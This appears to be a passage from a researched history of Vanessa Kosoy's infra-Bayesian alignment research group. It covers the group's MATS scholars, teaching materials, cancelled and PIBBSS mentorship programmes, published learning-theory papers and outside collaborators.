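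Each statement in this logic stands for a set of probability distributions. "A and B" stands for the overlap between the two sets, and "A or B" for both sets together with all the mixtures between them. The scholars wanted these operations to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the statements would change the result only slightly.

"And" turned out not to be continuous, which means that the result of joining two statements with it can jump even when the statements change smoothly. Suppose one statement puts a pointer at exactly 0 on a dial, and another puts it at exactly 0.001. They contradict each other, and they still do if the second number is 0.000001. But if the second number reaches 0, the statements are identical and agree.

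The scholars first tried allowing such jumps, but then translating a statement in two steps could give a different answer from translating it in one. Next they blurred each statement so that it also allowed for nearby positions. This made "and" continuous, but "and" could still magnify small differences, without limit if used repeatedly. They found no version that worked for the full logic, in which statements can be about other statements, and couldn't tell whether the failure was a technicality or had a deeper cause. A simpler logic for finite sets did work and was enough for all their examples.

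This lets the next person who tries skip four or five dead ends, but it would have earned nothing under the rules of ALTER's contest.

Szucs's other project began as a short piece on quantum logic, written during a research sprint in February 2023, and seems to have led to his later work on quantum physics for the US project. In quantum theory, one can divide the universe into possible histories in more than one way, and an agent's expected loss can depend on which division it uses. Writing as Yegreg, Szucs said he wanted to define losses by which computations the universe runs, so that they would keep their meaning when the description changed. In October 2023 Kosoy said that the cohort's most impressive work was still unpublished. She may have meant this project, since Szucs published it the following February.

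Viktoria Malyasova studied players who learn about one another. Nonrealizability arises here because players can rarely have a full hypothesis about an opponent as complicated as themselves. In *Fixed points in mortal population games* (2023), she considered large populations whose members meet at random for single games. After each game, every player has a fixed chance of dying and being replaced by a newborn with no memories. If that chance is 10 per cent, the population settles at 10 per cent newborns, 9 per cent who have played one game, 8.1 per cent who have played two, and so on.

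Malyasova proved that such a population always has at least one state in which the mix of memories stops changing. A player in that state faces the same mix of opponents in every game, so even a simple learner that assumes future opponents will behave like past ones can find the best reply if it lives long enough. With very long lives, play would come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Malyasova left open whether a population that starts in some other state would ever reach a stable one. Her result doesn't require infra-Bayesian players, because many ordinary Bayesian players would learn the same thing. It was groundwork for a comparison she had hoped to make between the two kinds of player.

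David Matolcsi was probably in this cohort too. On 28 February 2023, in the same weeks as the other scholars' work, he published two long posts. One was the critical review that Kosoy's applicants could later read, and the other compared the theory's guarantees with those of classical learning theory.

### The cohort of early 2024

Kosoy recruited for her next cohort in October 2023, calling it "Winter 2023". It is almost certainly the same cohort that she called "Winter 2024" when she released recordings of its lectures a year later, and that MATS calls 5.0. It met in early 2024. The recordings could not have been of lectures to the following winter's scholars, who had not yet started, and the first results from MATS 5.0 appeared in April 2024.

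She joined this round at the last moment. She had been planning an internship programme in Israel but postponed it indefinitely because of the war, and she invited people who had been interested in it to apply to MATS instead.

Ali Cataltepe worked on how much computation learning requires. Many learning algorithms treat the world as a machine that moves between a finite number of states, and they get slower as the number of states grows. That number can be huge even when the rule is short. For example, a machine that reads a binary string from left to right needs 1,024 states to check whether the tenth digit from the end is a one, because it must remember the last ten digits. In *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024) built such machines out of smaller parts, so that the length of a machine's description would be a better guide to how complicated the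 machine is.

An earlier version of this framework could not properly limit how long a machine would run, and the machine's output could grow exponentially with its input. Cataltepe added constraints to control both. BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risk, gave the project a grant, according to the April 2024 forum version. Kosoy later included string machines in a list of possible projects for new trainees.

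The other known project from about this time is a theory of bargaining. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (hannagabor, 2024) expands a draft by Kosoy into a description for people looking for a research direction. Each player begins with the most optimistic guess about the other that fits the evidence, and plays the best reply until events prove the guess wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates, so both players start by cheating. Each finds that the other won't accept this and tries a slightly less optimistic guess. Their demands fall until both can be met at once.

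The players then have to start cooperating at the same moment. hannagabor's solution uses "passwords", which are sequences of moves. A player may guess that the other will always cooperate after a particular sequence, and then play that sequence to test the guess. If both players finish their passwords at the same time, both guesses appear to be true and they continue to cooperate.

hannagabor proved that a player whose guesses include a true one will eventually do at least as well as that guess promises, in a simplified setting where no mistake is permanent. The claim that two players usually reach a deal that neither could improve without hurting the other is a conjecture. With three players it can fail, because two of them may settle on a deal and end the haggling when another outcome would have been better for someone and worse for nobody.

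In a later review, Kosoy called the post a potentially important step towards understanding how several agents interact. She admitted she was hardly impartial, since she had guided the work and it built on her ideas. She also wrote that the main argument was informal and that nobody had yet stated even a rigorous conjecture.

In most of these projects, the scholars developed ideas that Kosoy had sketched. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, described a typical project for future trainees as a clearer or more rigorous account of an existing idea, possibly with some basic proofs, and gave five projects by her MATS scholars as examples. This is a realistic goal for a few months, and it gave her readable accounts of ideas she had only had time to outline.

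### Where the scholars went

| Scholar | Cohort | Work | Known next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely Szucs | Winter 2022 | Infra-Bayesian logic; quantum physics | Researcher in the US project, until 2025 |
| Szucs's co-author | Winter 2022 | Infra-Bayesian logic | Unknown |
| Viktoria Malyasova | Winter 2022 | Learning in mortal populations | Unknown |
| David Matolcsi | Probably winter 2022 | Critical review of the theory | European AI Office |
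| Ali Cataltepe | Early 2024 | String machines | Published the results with Kosoy; otherwise unknown |
| hannagabor | Probably early 2024 | Haggling | Unknown |

One of these six people is known to have stayed with the agenda after the programme, and he had left by mid-2025. There may have been other scholars who published nothing, which would make the share who stayed lower. Some of those in the table may have continued on their own without announcing it.

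MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. That figure includes everyone who stayed in the field, whereas Kosoy needed people who would stay with her agenda. Matolcsi, for example, went on to work at the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for AI models. That is a good result for a programme that trains people for AI safety in general, but it did not help Kosoy's group, which needs mathematicians.

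Still, MATS compares well with the group's other ways of finding people. The contest had produced no hire, and ALTER had to commit to a salary for the job it advertised before it knew how well Weinstein would do. With a MATS scholar, Kosoy could see several months of work first, and neither side owed the other anything if it went badly.

No published project shows that she mentored a later MATS cohort. Her MATS profile gives her CORAL title, so someone has updated it since, but she later directed applicants to PIBBSS.

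### The first attempts to explain the theory

Appel and Kosoy, posting as Diffractor and Vanessa, warned readers in 2020 that their sequence had "the math textbook issue", meaning that each new concept depends on earlier ones, so nobody can take it in at one sitting. LessWrong's list of posts on the theory gives an estimated reading time of 82 minutes for the three main posts of August 2020 and another 153 minutes for five posts of proofs. Those estimates suit ordinary prose, and mathematics takes far longer to read.

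The theory is difficult partly because it is so general. If only a few outcomes are possible, a probability distribution is a short list of numbers, and a set of distributions is a shape that one can often draw. Appel and Kosoy also wanted to cover infinitely many outcomes, which requires functional analysis, a subject that many computer scientists never study.

In March 2022, Demski advertised for someone to explain the theory. The advertisement got 130 points in votes from LessWrong readers, compared with 111 for the introduction to the theory itself. That September, Appel and others published a set of exercises titled "Part 1", though LessWrong's list has no second part. A series of videos for beginners followed three weeks later and got 140 points, more than any of the original posts. The hire that came out of the advertisement may have led to the exercises, the videos or both, since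 the timing fits.

Newcomers also wrote their own introductions. Adam Shimi, later a judge of ALTER's contest, published one in January 2021. Two more appeared in May 2022, and Matolcsi, Lorxus and a user called CarolusRenniusVitellius each added one in 2023. Some of the six may have written mainly to learn the subject, but there would have been less need for the later introductions if an early one had worked well for most readers.

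Matolcsi's introduction to infra-Bayesianism won most of the bounty that readers had raised for an explanation in terms of game theory. He was also one of the theory's main critics, and he posted the introduction on 26 April 2023, about an hour after publishing a new objection to it. His case suggests that some people reject the theory even though they understand it.

In a later comment, one of the inventors of infra-Bayesianism, apparently Appel, wrote that he could now explain much of the theory from scratch better than the existing posts did. He was working on a "living textbook" that he would update as the theory developed. A reader who was preparing a course asked for a public version. The group now sends beginners to a text by another author.

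### Lectures and a trial course

In October 2024 Kosoy put the lectures she had given to her second MATS cohort on YouTube. They cover much of the agenda, but leave out infra-Bayesian physicalism and her work on agents that reason about their own thinking. MATS staff helped record the lectures, and her spouse, Marcus Ogren, edited them. Kosoy apologised for the poor sound. The lectures took the group little extra work, since she had already had to prepare them for her scholars.

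Szucs then taught a course for people who weren't ready for those lectures. It grew out of problems he had written for an AI safety workshop in summer 2024. He and Alex Flint, of the Monastic Academy, a training centre, realised that teaching everything needed to solve the problems would take a long time. They decided to try six weeks first, at four hours a week, beginning in March 2025. When they announced the course, they asked for the mathematical skill of a university mathematics student, but not for a degree.

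Applicants had to attempt two problems, one meant to be fairly easy and the other hard, so that the organisers could pick a class of similar ability. Those admitted paid $200. They got $25 back for each week they attended and the last $50 for finishing, so a student who completed the course paid nothing. ARIA's money covered the refunds, which gave students a reason to keep attending the online course.

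The course covered standard learning theory, such as how many examples a learner needs to be confident in a rule. The organisers had left infra-Bayesianism for later courses. They reported a very promising number of applications, but ALTER announced Szucs's departure about three months after the course ended, and the organisers had no plans to repeat the course. The recordings, homework and notes are online with Kosoy's *lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, though people who use them now have no teacher to mark their work.

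### Brittany Gelb's sequence

Brittany Gelb wrote the most thorough teaching material, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, and published its five parts between May and December 2025. Diffractor and Vanessa now tell readers at the top of their own introduction to start with hers. They call their notation obsolete and say they didn't write the old sequence with teaching in mind.

Gelb begins with *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), which gives the reasons for wanting the theory. She then spends a whole part on ordinary reinforcement learning and replaces single probability distributions with sets only in the third part, so a reader who knows the standard theory can see which pieces are new.

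The fourth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* shows how the sets can be useful. A robot might plan its route room by room and ignore its exact position. Its chance of getting through a door depends on where in the room it stands, so a map of rooms can't give one correct number. The map can give a range, and if the robot plans for the worst value in that range, the performance its plan guarantees also holds when exact positions are taken into account. In the fifth part, Gelb covers puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the prizes accordingly. Her agents face each puzzle many times and can learn from the results.

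LessWrong estimates that her five parts take 79 minutes to read, almost the same as the three main posts of 2020, and that her proofs take 24 minutes, compared with 153 for the 2020 proofs. Her proofs are shorter mostly because she used plain sets for as long as possible, which left her less to prove.

It is unclear who paid Gelb, if anyone did. ARIA may have, since it was already funding a course on the same agenda when her first part appeared, but the last part came out after ARIA's year of funding was due to end.

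### Whether the repairs answered the critics

The complaint about the texts was fair, and the authors have largely accepted it by recommending someone else's text. More than five years passed between the first posts and a complete introduction that they were happy to recommend. By then, ALTER's first hire and its contest had both disappointed, though better texts might not have changed either outcome.

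Few people could have written such a text, which helps explain the delay. Appel also kept finding simpler ways to present the mathematics, so an early textbook would soon have needed rewriting.

It is too early to judge how well Gelb's sequence works. Readers gave her first part 57 points and her fifth 16, a drop similar to that from 111 to 22 across the three main posts of 2020. Votes are a crude measure because most series lose readers as they go on, and LessWrong's figures date from soon after her last part appeared. A better test would be whether scholars who start with her text reach new results sooner than Malyasova or Szucs could.

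Clearer writing also can't remove the need for research skill. Kosoy's 2025 requirements for trainees still included original theorems and a strong mathematical background. Gelb's sequence should save such people weeks of work on the basics, and it lets others find out quickly whether they want to go further. But Appel and Kosoy warn that the old sequence contains results that nobody has written up elsewhere, so a researcher who needs them has to learn the obsolete notation as well.

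## The group's own mentorship programme and the PIBBSS fellowship

MATS set the dates, location and pay for Kosoy's scholars. She also planned two training programmes of her own, but neither took place. She postponed the first because of a war and cancelled the second for lack of money. Since 2025 she has mentored through the PIBBSS fellowship, which finds and pays the trainees.

### The internship in Israel

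The first plan was an internship in 2023 that would have brought people interested in the agenda to Israel for a short period. Interns could have worked in the same room as Kosoy, whereas her MATS scholars met her on a weekly video call. She never officially announced the plan, but when it fell through she told people, because she thought enough of them had heard of it.

The war began on 7 October 2023, and by the end of the month she had postponed the internship indefinitely. ALTER has not reported reviving it. The plan might have failed even without the war, because ALTER could not afford to hire the research manager it wanted that year.

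### A summer programme for two to four people

On 16 February 2025 Kosoy asked LessWrong readers whether they would join a three-month programme that summer. She was still working out the logistics and funding. This plan depended much less on Israel, because participants would work online from 31 May to 31 August except during a two-week workshop in June, which she could hold in Israel or Europe. She promised to pay for their travel and lodging and give them a stipend, but did not specify the stipend's amount.

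She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. Applicants didn't need a degree, but they had to have proved original theorems, and a strong candidate would have written at least one paper. They also had to be considering alignment research as a long-term career. She would send them a test with several mathematical problems in early April and choose two to four people in early May.

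Each participant would pick from her list a project similar in scale to those of her MATS scholars. One likely topic was which decision rules an agent can learn to follow when it works with sets of probabilities. If the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, an agent that uses maximin values a ticket paying $10 on heads at its worst-case expected value, $4. A less cautious agent might use the midpoint between the worst and best cases, $5.50. A participant could ask whether the learning guarantees for the first agent also hold for the second.

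The best participants would be "prime candidates" for grants or research posts afterwards, but Kosoy had yet to create those posts.

### What held people back

Within weeks Kosoy described interest as "modest", without giving a number, and asked readers who had decided against applying to tell her why. Only one reader, Gurkenglas, seems to have answered. They had put off the decision until after the online learning theory course because the timing had made the two seem loosely connected, which was a reasonable guess since Szucs was teaching the course. Kosoy's early impression may therefore have missed people who were waiting for the course to finish.

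Another reader, Vinayak Pathak, had asked to see the list of projects before spending time on an application. Kosoy responded by adding nine examples to the announcement.

Neither reader objected to the agenda itself, and both obstacles were easy to remove. But two comments are poor evidence about other readers, because anyone who read the requirements and gave up had little reason to say so.

The timing may have put off more people than either reader's concern did. Successful applicants would have had less than a month between hearing from Kosoy and starting, and many academics make their summer plans earlier than that. PIBBSS closed applications for its own summer 2025 fellowship on 26 January, three weeks before Kosoy announced her programme. Her applicants would also have had to solve the test problems without knowing what the stipend was or whether the programme would go ahead.

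The small number of qualified people probably mattered too. Kosoy's announcement of the programme got 54 points and five comments on LessWrong. Her 2023 call for MATS scholars also got 54 points, and the announcement of the beginners' course got 63 points and 33 comments. Votes and comments don't show how many people applied, but they are consistent with a forum where many people wanted to learn the subject and few had already proved theorems.

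### Why the programme did not run

Interest in the programme was modest, but Kosoy wanted at most four people, so a handful of good applicants would have been enough. She cancelled it in a note added to the announcement, and the only reason she gave was a lack of funding, which the programme needed to pay stipends.

The two problems may still have made each other worse. A funder could hesitate to back a programme with few applicants, and a strong applicant could prefer a programme with a confirmed stipend. Kosoy did not say whether any funder had turned her down, or why.

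Kosoy published no budget, but an earlier grant gives a rough idea of the cost. In 2023 the LTFF gave PIBBSS $100,000 for six more fellows, or nearly $17,000 each. At that rate, two to four participants would have cost between $33,000 and $67,000. This estimate may be too low, because PIBBSS was adding people to an existing programme, while Kosoy had to organise hers from scratch.

Even the higher figure is only about a sixth of the $400,000 that the group and Kosoy spent in a year. But most of that money went to salaries, and ARIA was paying for research she had agreed to in advance. ALTER announced new funding for the group in July 2025, too late for a programme that was due to start in May.

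In the note, Kosoy suggested that people who wanted her as a mentor apply to PIBBSS. The fellowship's deadline for that summer had passed before she announced her own programme, so this advice could help them only from the following year.

### How PIBBSS runs its fellowship

PIBBSS originally stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence but has kept the old name for the fellowship, which it has run since 2022. It recruits people with a doctorate, or close to one, in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and mathematics, and pairs each with a mentor in AI safety for about three months.

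For its winter 2026–27 round, PIBBSS asked applicants for a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words. Applicants did not need to have a project in mind. Those who passed this stage would develop one and find a mentor over several interviews. PIBBSS planned for about 20 fellows, with a shared office, regular talks, opening and closing retreats, and a final symposium.

The 2024 round was smaller. In its retrospective, PIBBSS listed 12 fellows and a newly hired programme director. The fellows could work from a shared AI safety office in London. One of them, Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a model's possible settings affects what it learns. ALTER's advertisements on alignment forums would probably not have reached an established mathematician like him.

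Six of the eight mentors who rated their projects gave the results at least 7 out of 10, and most found the mentoring more useful than their typical work. These numbers are small, and PIBBSS reported them itself while looking for support. It also named weaknesses, including too little structured help for fellows after the summer.

### Matthias Mayer in 2025

According to ALTER, Kosoy mentored one PIBBSS fellow in 2025, Matthias Mayer. He probably did not come from her cancelled programme, because PIBBSS had stopped taking applications before she proposed it.

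ALTER did not describe his project. Mayer, if he is the Matthias G. Mayer who posts on the alignment forums, had already written about "structural independence", which two dice can illustrate. Two quantities are structurally independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other, however the dice are loaded. The numbers on the two dice meet this condition because the rolls have no common source. The first number and the remainder when the total is divided by six do not, because they are independent only if the second die is fair.

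Mayer's posts extend a theory of this from finite to infinite sets of outcomes, with proofs. If he is the same person, he arrived with the record of original theorems that Kosoy had asked of her own applicants. Magdalena Wache had also worked on a closely related theory at PIBBSS the year before.

### The 2026 call

For summer 2026, Principles of Intelligence offered fellows $4,000 a month and help with housing in London. Kosoy signed up as a mentor, with nearly the same requirements and teaching plans as in her own programme.

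| | Kosoy's plan for 2025 | PIBBSS, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the trainees | Kosoy, with a mathematics test | PIBBSS could apply its own criteria as well as Kosoy's |
| Pay | A stipend of unstated size | $4,000 a month and help with housing |
| Place | Online, with two weeks in Israel or Europe | London |
| Dates | 31 May to 31 August | June to September |
| Projects | From Kosoy's list | From Kosoy's list |
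| Afterwards | Grants or posts she hoped to create | Possibly a paid fellowship at CORAL |

Kosoy posted the call for applicants on LessWrong on the morning of 14 January 2026, the day of the deadline. Unless PIBBSS extended the deadline, a reader who first learned of her place there from the post had about a day to apply, though the earlier note had pointed people towards PIBBSS. She had also joined MATS at the last moment in 2023. A mentor who depends on someone else's timetable can easily lose applicants this way.

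Kosoy told applicants that CORAL might offer exceptional fellows a further paid fellowship, depending on funding and other circumstances. This was a little more definite than the posts she had hoped to create a year earlier, but PIBBSS fellows tend to have other options. Former fellows have gone on to the AI company Anthropic, AISI, Oxford and Harvard. In the notice for the 2026 fellowship, Principles of Intelligence also advertised far more secure jobs for mathematicians. These were two-year posts at the Fields Institute in Toronto, working on the mathematics of interpreting AI models for 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year.

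It is unclear who worked with Kosoy in London that summer, what they worked on, or whether CORAL offered anyone a job. By mid-2026 CORAL had funding until about the end of 2027, so it may have been able to afford a new hire, though a post starting that autumn would have had secure funding for little more than a year.

### What the group saves and what it gives up

Mentoring through PIBBSS requires little from the group beyond Kosoy's time. She doesn't have to find money for stipends and housing, and having less administrative work may matter nearly as much, since the group has no full-time manager.

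Columbia University's *Job Opportunity* lists a salary of $90,000 to $140,000 for a director to run PIBBSS's two fellowships a year. If each fellowship has about 20 fellows, the director's salary comes to between $2,250 and $3,500 per fellow. Principles of Intelligence also offered $80,000 to $100,000 for an event and operations specialist. If Kosoy had hired someone at that salary for three months, it would have cost between $5,000 and $12,500 for each of her two to four participants. Doing the work herself would have taken time from research and mentoring.

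In exchange, she gives up some control over who gets in. PIBBSS may turn away someone she wants for non-mathematical reasons. The application stages it describes don't include a mathematics test, although she might learn much of the same from an interview. She probably gets fewer trainees too. PIBBSS had at least nine mentors for its 12 fellows in 2024, so most of them probably had one fellow each, and ALTER named only Mayer in 2025.

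The workshop may be the larger loss. For two weeks, everyone there would have been learning the same theory, and a participant stuck on a proof could have asked Kosoy or another participant for help. PIBBSS fellows work alongside more people for longer, but most of those people work on different subjects, and Kosoy lives in Israel. Working in London for three months is also harder than working from home for someone with a family or a teaching job.

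PIBBSS also has money problems. It dropped its closing retreat in 2024 to save money and waited for funding before opening the 2025 round. Its funders in 2024 included SFF and the LTFF, on which Kosoy's research has also relied. PIBBSS is still easier to fund than a programme of Kosoy's own would be, because a donor can judge it by what dozens of fellows in many fields went on to do, without having to decide whether infra-Bayesianism is worth learning.

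## University ties, publications and outside collaborators

Many of the people who could extend Kosoy's theory work or study at universities, and the group's advertisements on alignment forums seldom reached them. Kosoy returned to university, finished a master's thesis in 2024 and then began a doctorate. The group has since published in a leading journal and at the main conference on learning theory, the mathematics of what a machine can learn and how quickly. But few established academics have joined the work.

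### Two degrees

Kosoy wrote her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and put it online in May 2024. Her adviser was the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz. In 2009 he co-wrote a paper on "agnostic" online learning, in which a learner assumes nothing about the world and only tries to do nearly as well as the best rule in a given collection. Kosoy's thesis took a different approach to the same problem, that the true description of the world may not be among those the learner considers.

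Kosoy then joined Shay Moran's group at the Technion as a doctoral student. By mid-2025 she had written on her forum profile that her doctoral research and her work for CORAL and ALTER were "one and the same", so she must have enrolled within about a year of finishing the thesis.

Because the two jobs overlap, the doctorate takes little time away from the agenda. It also gives her a supervisor, which she did not have as a MIRI associate. She has an audience of mathematicians too, and in January 2026 she presented new results at the Technion in a talk titled *Ambiguous online learning*.

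Moran works on closely related mathematics. With three colleagues, he developed a theory of "partial concept classes", in which a hypothesis may leave some inputs without an answer. In her June 2025 preprint, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy treats those classes as a simple special case of her setting, and one of her main bounds uses a measure of complexity from that theory. Moran is not a co-author of any of her four recent papers on the agenda, but doctoral students in mathematics often publish alone, so this isn't strong evidence that he lacks interest.

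### Three reviewed papers and a preprint

Kosoy submitted an abridged version of the thesis to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) in November 2024, and the journal published it as *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* in July 2025. JMLR is one of the leading machine learning journals and has room for long proofs that would not fit in most conference papers.

The group's other two reviewed papers appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), where specialists judge one another's theorems. Shalev-Shwartz's 2009 paper also appeared there, as did a 2008 result that the group uses to show that one of its own bounds is nearly optimal.

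| Paper | Authors | Where | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | Kosoy | JMLR, July 2025 | 75 pages |
| *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* | Appel and Kosoy | COLT 2025 | 83 pages |
| *Ambiguous Online Learning* | Kosoy | COLT 2026 | 38 pages |
| *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* | Kosoy and Pathak | Preprint, October 2026 | Not applicable |

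The academic titles use "imprecise" and "robust" instead of "infra-Bayesian". On LessWrong, Kosoy announced the thesis as "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits" and the first COLT paper as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory". Learning theorists already know the terms in the academic titles, so they can more easily see how the papers relate to existing work, but someone who searches for infra-Bayesianism may miss them.

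The group also connects its work to older research more carefully than it once did. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) place their work in a tradition that includes Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, who decades earlier developed theories that represent beliefs as sets of probabilities. Kosoy's university training may be one reason for the change, but reviewers expect such a history anyway.

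### What the papers prove

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and sees the result of each choice. Normally each machine has fixed odds that the learner has to discover. In Kosoy's version, each machine has a set of possible odds, and an adversary can pick different odds from that set each round.

Suppose one machine pays $1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, and another pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. In the worst case they pay an average of 40 cents and 30 cents a round, so a player who knew these ranges would choose the first machine and expect at least $400 over 1,000 rounds. The learner has to work out the ranges as it plays, and its regret is $400 minus what it earns on average over those rounds.

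This is a more lenient standard than usual. If the second machine paid 90 cents every round, a learner that earned $400 from the first would still have no regret. But the guarantee holds for every hypothesis on the learner's list that fits what happens. If the list also included the hypothesis that the second machine always pays 90 cents on average, the learner would have to earn close to $900.

Kosoy proved that, for a large class of these problems, regret over *T* rounds grows only about as fast as the square root of *T*. Ignoring constant factors, the total loss would be about $100 over 10,000 rounds, or one cent a round. In a later comment on *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, she described the work as a toy-model test. It showed that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn from a realistic amount of data, at least in this setting. She left open whether algorithms of this kind would have a place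 in the final theory.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the approach to problems with richer feedback, including a basic form of reinforcement learning. A reader of the forum announcement, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, asked for a gentler explanation and was told to read the paper, which has all its results in the first 13 pages and proofs in the other 70.

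In the second COLT paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2026) studies prediction rather than choice. The learner may name several possible outcomes at once. For example, it might read a computer program one symbol at a time and predict what can come next. If a Python file begins with "2=", the next symbol has to be another "=". After "2==", it could be "3" or "x", but not "#".

A prediction is correct if it includes the symbol that comes next and leaves out every symbol that is not allowed there. If the learner names only "3" and the file continues with "x", it is overconfident. Also naming "#" would make it underconfident, because the language's rules don't allow that symbol there.

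Kosoy showed that, apart from logarithmic factors, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over *N* predictions either stays below a fixed limit, grows like the square root of *N*, or grows in proportion to *N*. Which of the three applies depends on two measures of how complex the list of hypotheses is. In the forum announcement, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, she called the paper her "first rigorous foray into compositional learning theory".

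### A faster learner, with help from GPT-6

The learner in the thesis did not need too much data, but nobody had an algorithm that could process the data quickly. Kosoy later commented that this was probably because nobody had looked for one yet.

She and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case, in which the possible choices and the possible outcomes each fill a ball and the hypotheses are linear. Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle), make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. With the simplex, finding the best choice is hard even if the learner already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy's guess was therefore right for the special case but too optimistic for some similar ones.

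Their first algorithm makes the same choice for a block of *n* rounds, then compares the average outcome with the averages its predictions allowed. If the average fits, the block adds about √*n* to the regret. There are at most *T*/*n* such blocks, so together they contribute about *T*/√*n*. A block whose average doesn't fit can add as much as *n*, but there can be only a few of these. Total regret is smallest when *n* is about *T*^(2/3), and it is then also about *T*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

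OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked from the two researchers' notes and improved this bound to about the square root of *T*, or 1,000 over a million rounds. The better algorithm checks the outcomes after every round and ends the block as soon as they look surprising enough, which limits the loss from a bad choice. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix over many rounds of feedback. Such help could matter a great deal to a group that could not raise the money for a third mathematician in early 2025.

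### The co-authors

Between them, Kosoy, Appel and Vinayak Pathak wrote the four papers. Pathak lists CORAL as his only affiliation, so none of the papers has an author from outside the group.

Pathak is presumably the reader of that name who asked to see the project list when Kosoy announced her mentorship programme in February 2025. If so, the announcement helped the group find a researcher, although the programme never ran. It is unclear whether CORAL employs him. ARIA and Coefficient Giving supported the paper he wrote with Kosoy.

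In mid-2025, ALTER named one outside collaborator, Jean-Marie Droz, who was working with Kosoy on "ambidistributions". These describe an agent that controls part of what happens and is uncertain about the rest in a way that single probabilities can't express. ALTER did not report where Droz worked or how he came to the project. Kosoy and Pathak's paper cites no joint paper by Kosoy and Droz, though ambidistributions may not have been relevant to it.

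### Other people's use of the theory

The clearest case of outsiders building on infra-Bayesianism is the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent is a computer program for simple problems in which its choices do not change its surroundings. None of the paper's 15 authors belongs to CORAL.

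A set of probability distributions usually has infinitely many members, so the program stores only the corners of the set, where the worst case always lies. If a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7, the program needs to store only 0.4 and 0.7, because one of those two values is the worst case for any bet. It attaches a scale and an offset to each stored distribution, following the method that Kosoy and Appel devised for updating.

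The agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents in a test where the odds were partly unknown. That is expected of an agent designed for the worst case, so the test is better evidence that the theory can run on a computer than that it's useful in practice.

The infra-Bayesian agent also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem by taking only a closed box, when it could also have taken an open one containing $1,000. In the problem, a predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the open one. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, players who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and players who take both get $11,000.

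The team came together through SPAR, a research programme that pairs participants with mentors. Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago mentored the team, and most of the other authors listed university affiliations, from MIT to Buenos Aires. SPAR and an organisation called Kairos provided money and support. The authors presented their work at a workshop of the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. The work therefore reached academics, but no university research group had adopted the theory as its own project.

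When Aryal and colleagues survey earlier work on infra-Bayesianism, they cite the 2020 forum posts and Brittany Gelb's writing, but not the group's papers in JMLR and at COLT. So they seem to have come to the theory through the alignment community and its teaching material.

Established learning theorists have independently reached similar questions. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) study a learner that must give one of several acceptable answers, as a chatbot does when replying to a prompt. All three work at the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute in Canada. Shai Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz co-wrote the 2009 paper on agnostic learning.

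As in Kosoy's second COLT paper, each of their hypotheses gives a set of labels for every input, but their learner names only one label, whereas hers has to name a set. They also cover the case where no hypothesis is exactly right, which she left out. In that case, if the learner is afterwards shown one acceptable label but not whether its own was acceptable, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with just three hypotheses. If it is shown every acceptable label, its regret for the same three hypotheses stays below a fixed limit.

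Pour and colleagues first posted their paper about eight months after Kosoy's preprint, but their survey of related research doesn't mention her work. Kosoy and Pathak do cite the Waterloo paper, which they describe as close in spirit to robust bandits. The paper is evidence that mainstream theorists are interested in hypotheses with several permitted answers, but not that those theorists are following the group's work.

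### ALTER's approaches to academics

ALTER also tried to interest academics in AI safety more directly. In 2022 it held a conference at the Technion for researchers in Israel, with several speakers from abroad, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. ALTER judged that the conference had raised the profile of AI safety in Israel and helped it find possible collaborators. It named one, Ram Rachum, who did not work on Kosoy's agenda. Kosoy later enrolled in a doctorate at the Technion, but ALTER's updates do not link this to the conference.

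By mid-2023 ALTER was also helping support a workshop on singular learning theory, a separate branch of mathematics, and had hosted a private discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky for 20 people in Israel. It reported no collaboration on the learning-theoretic agenda from either event.

ALTER's 2023 form for people interested in mathematical alignment drew well over 100 responses. It covered several research programmes, not only Kosoy's, and was open to everyone from undergraduates to professors, so the total doesn't show how many established academics replied or how many people wanted to work on infra-Bayesianism. ALTER's later updates do not mention any joint research on Kosoy's agenda resulting from the form.

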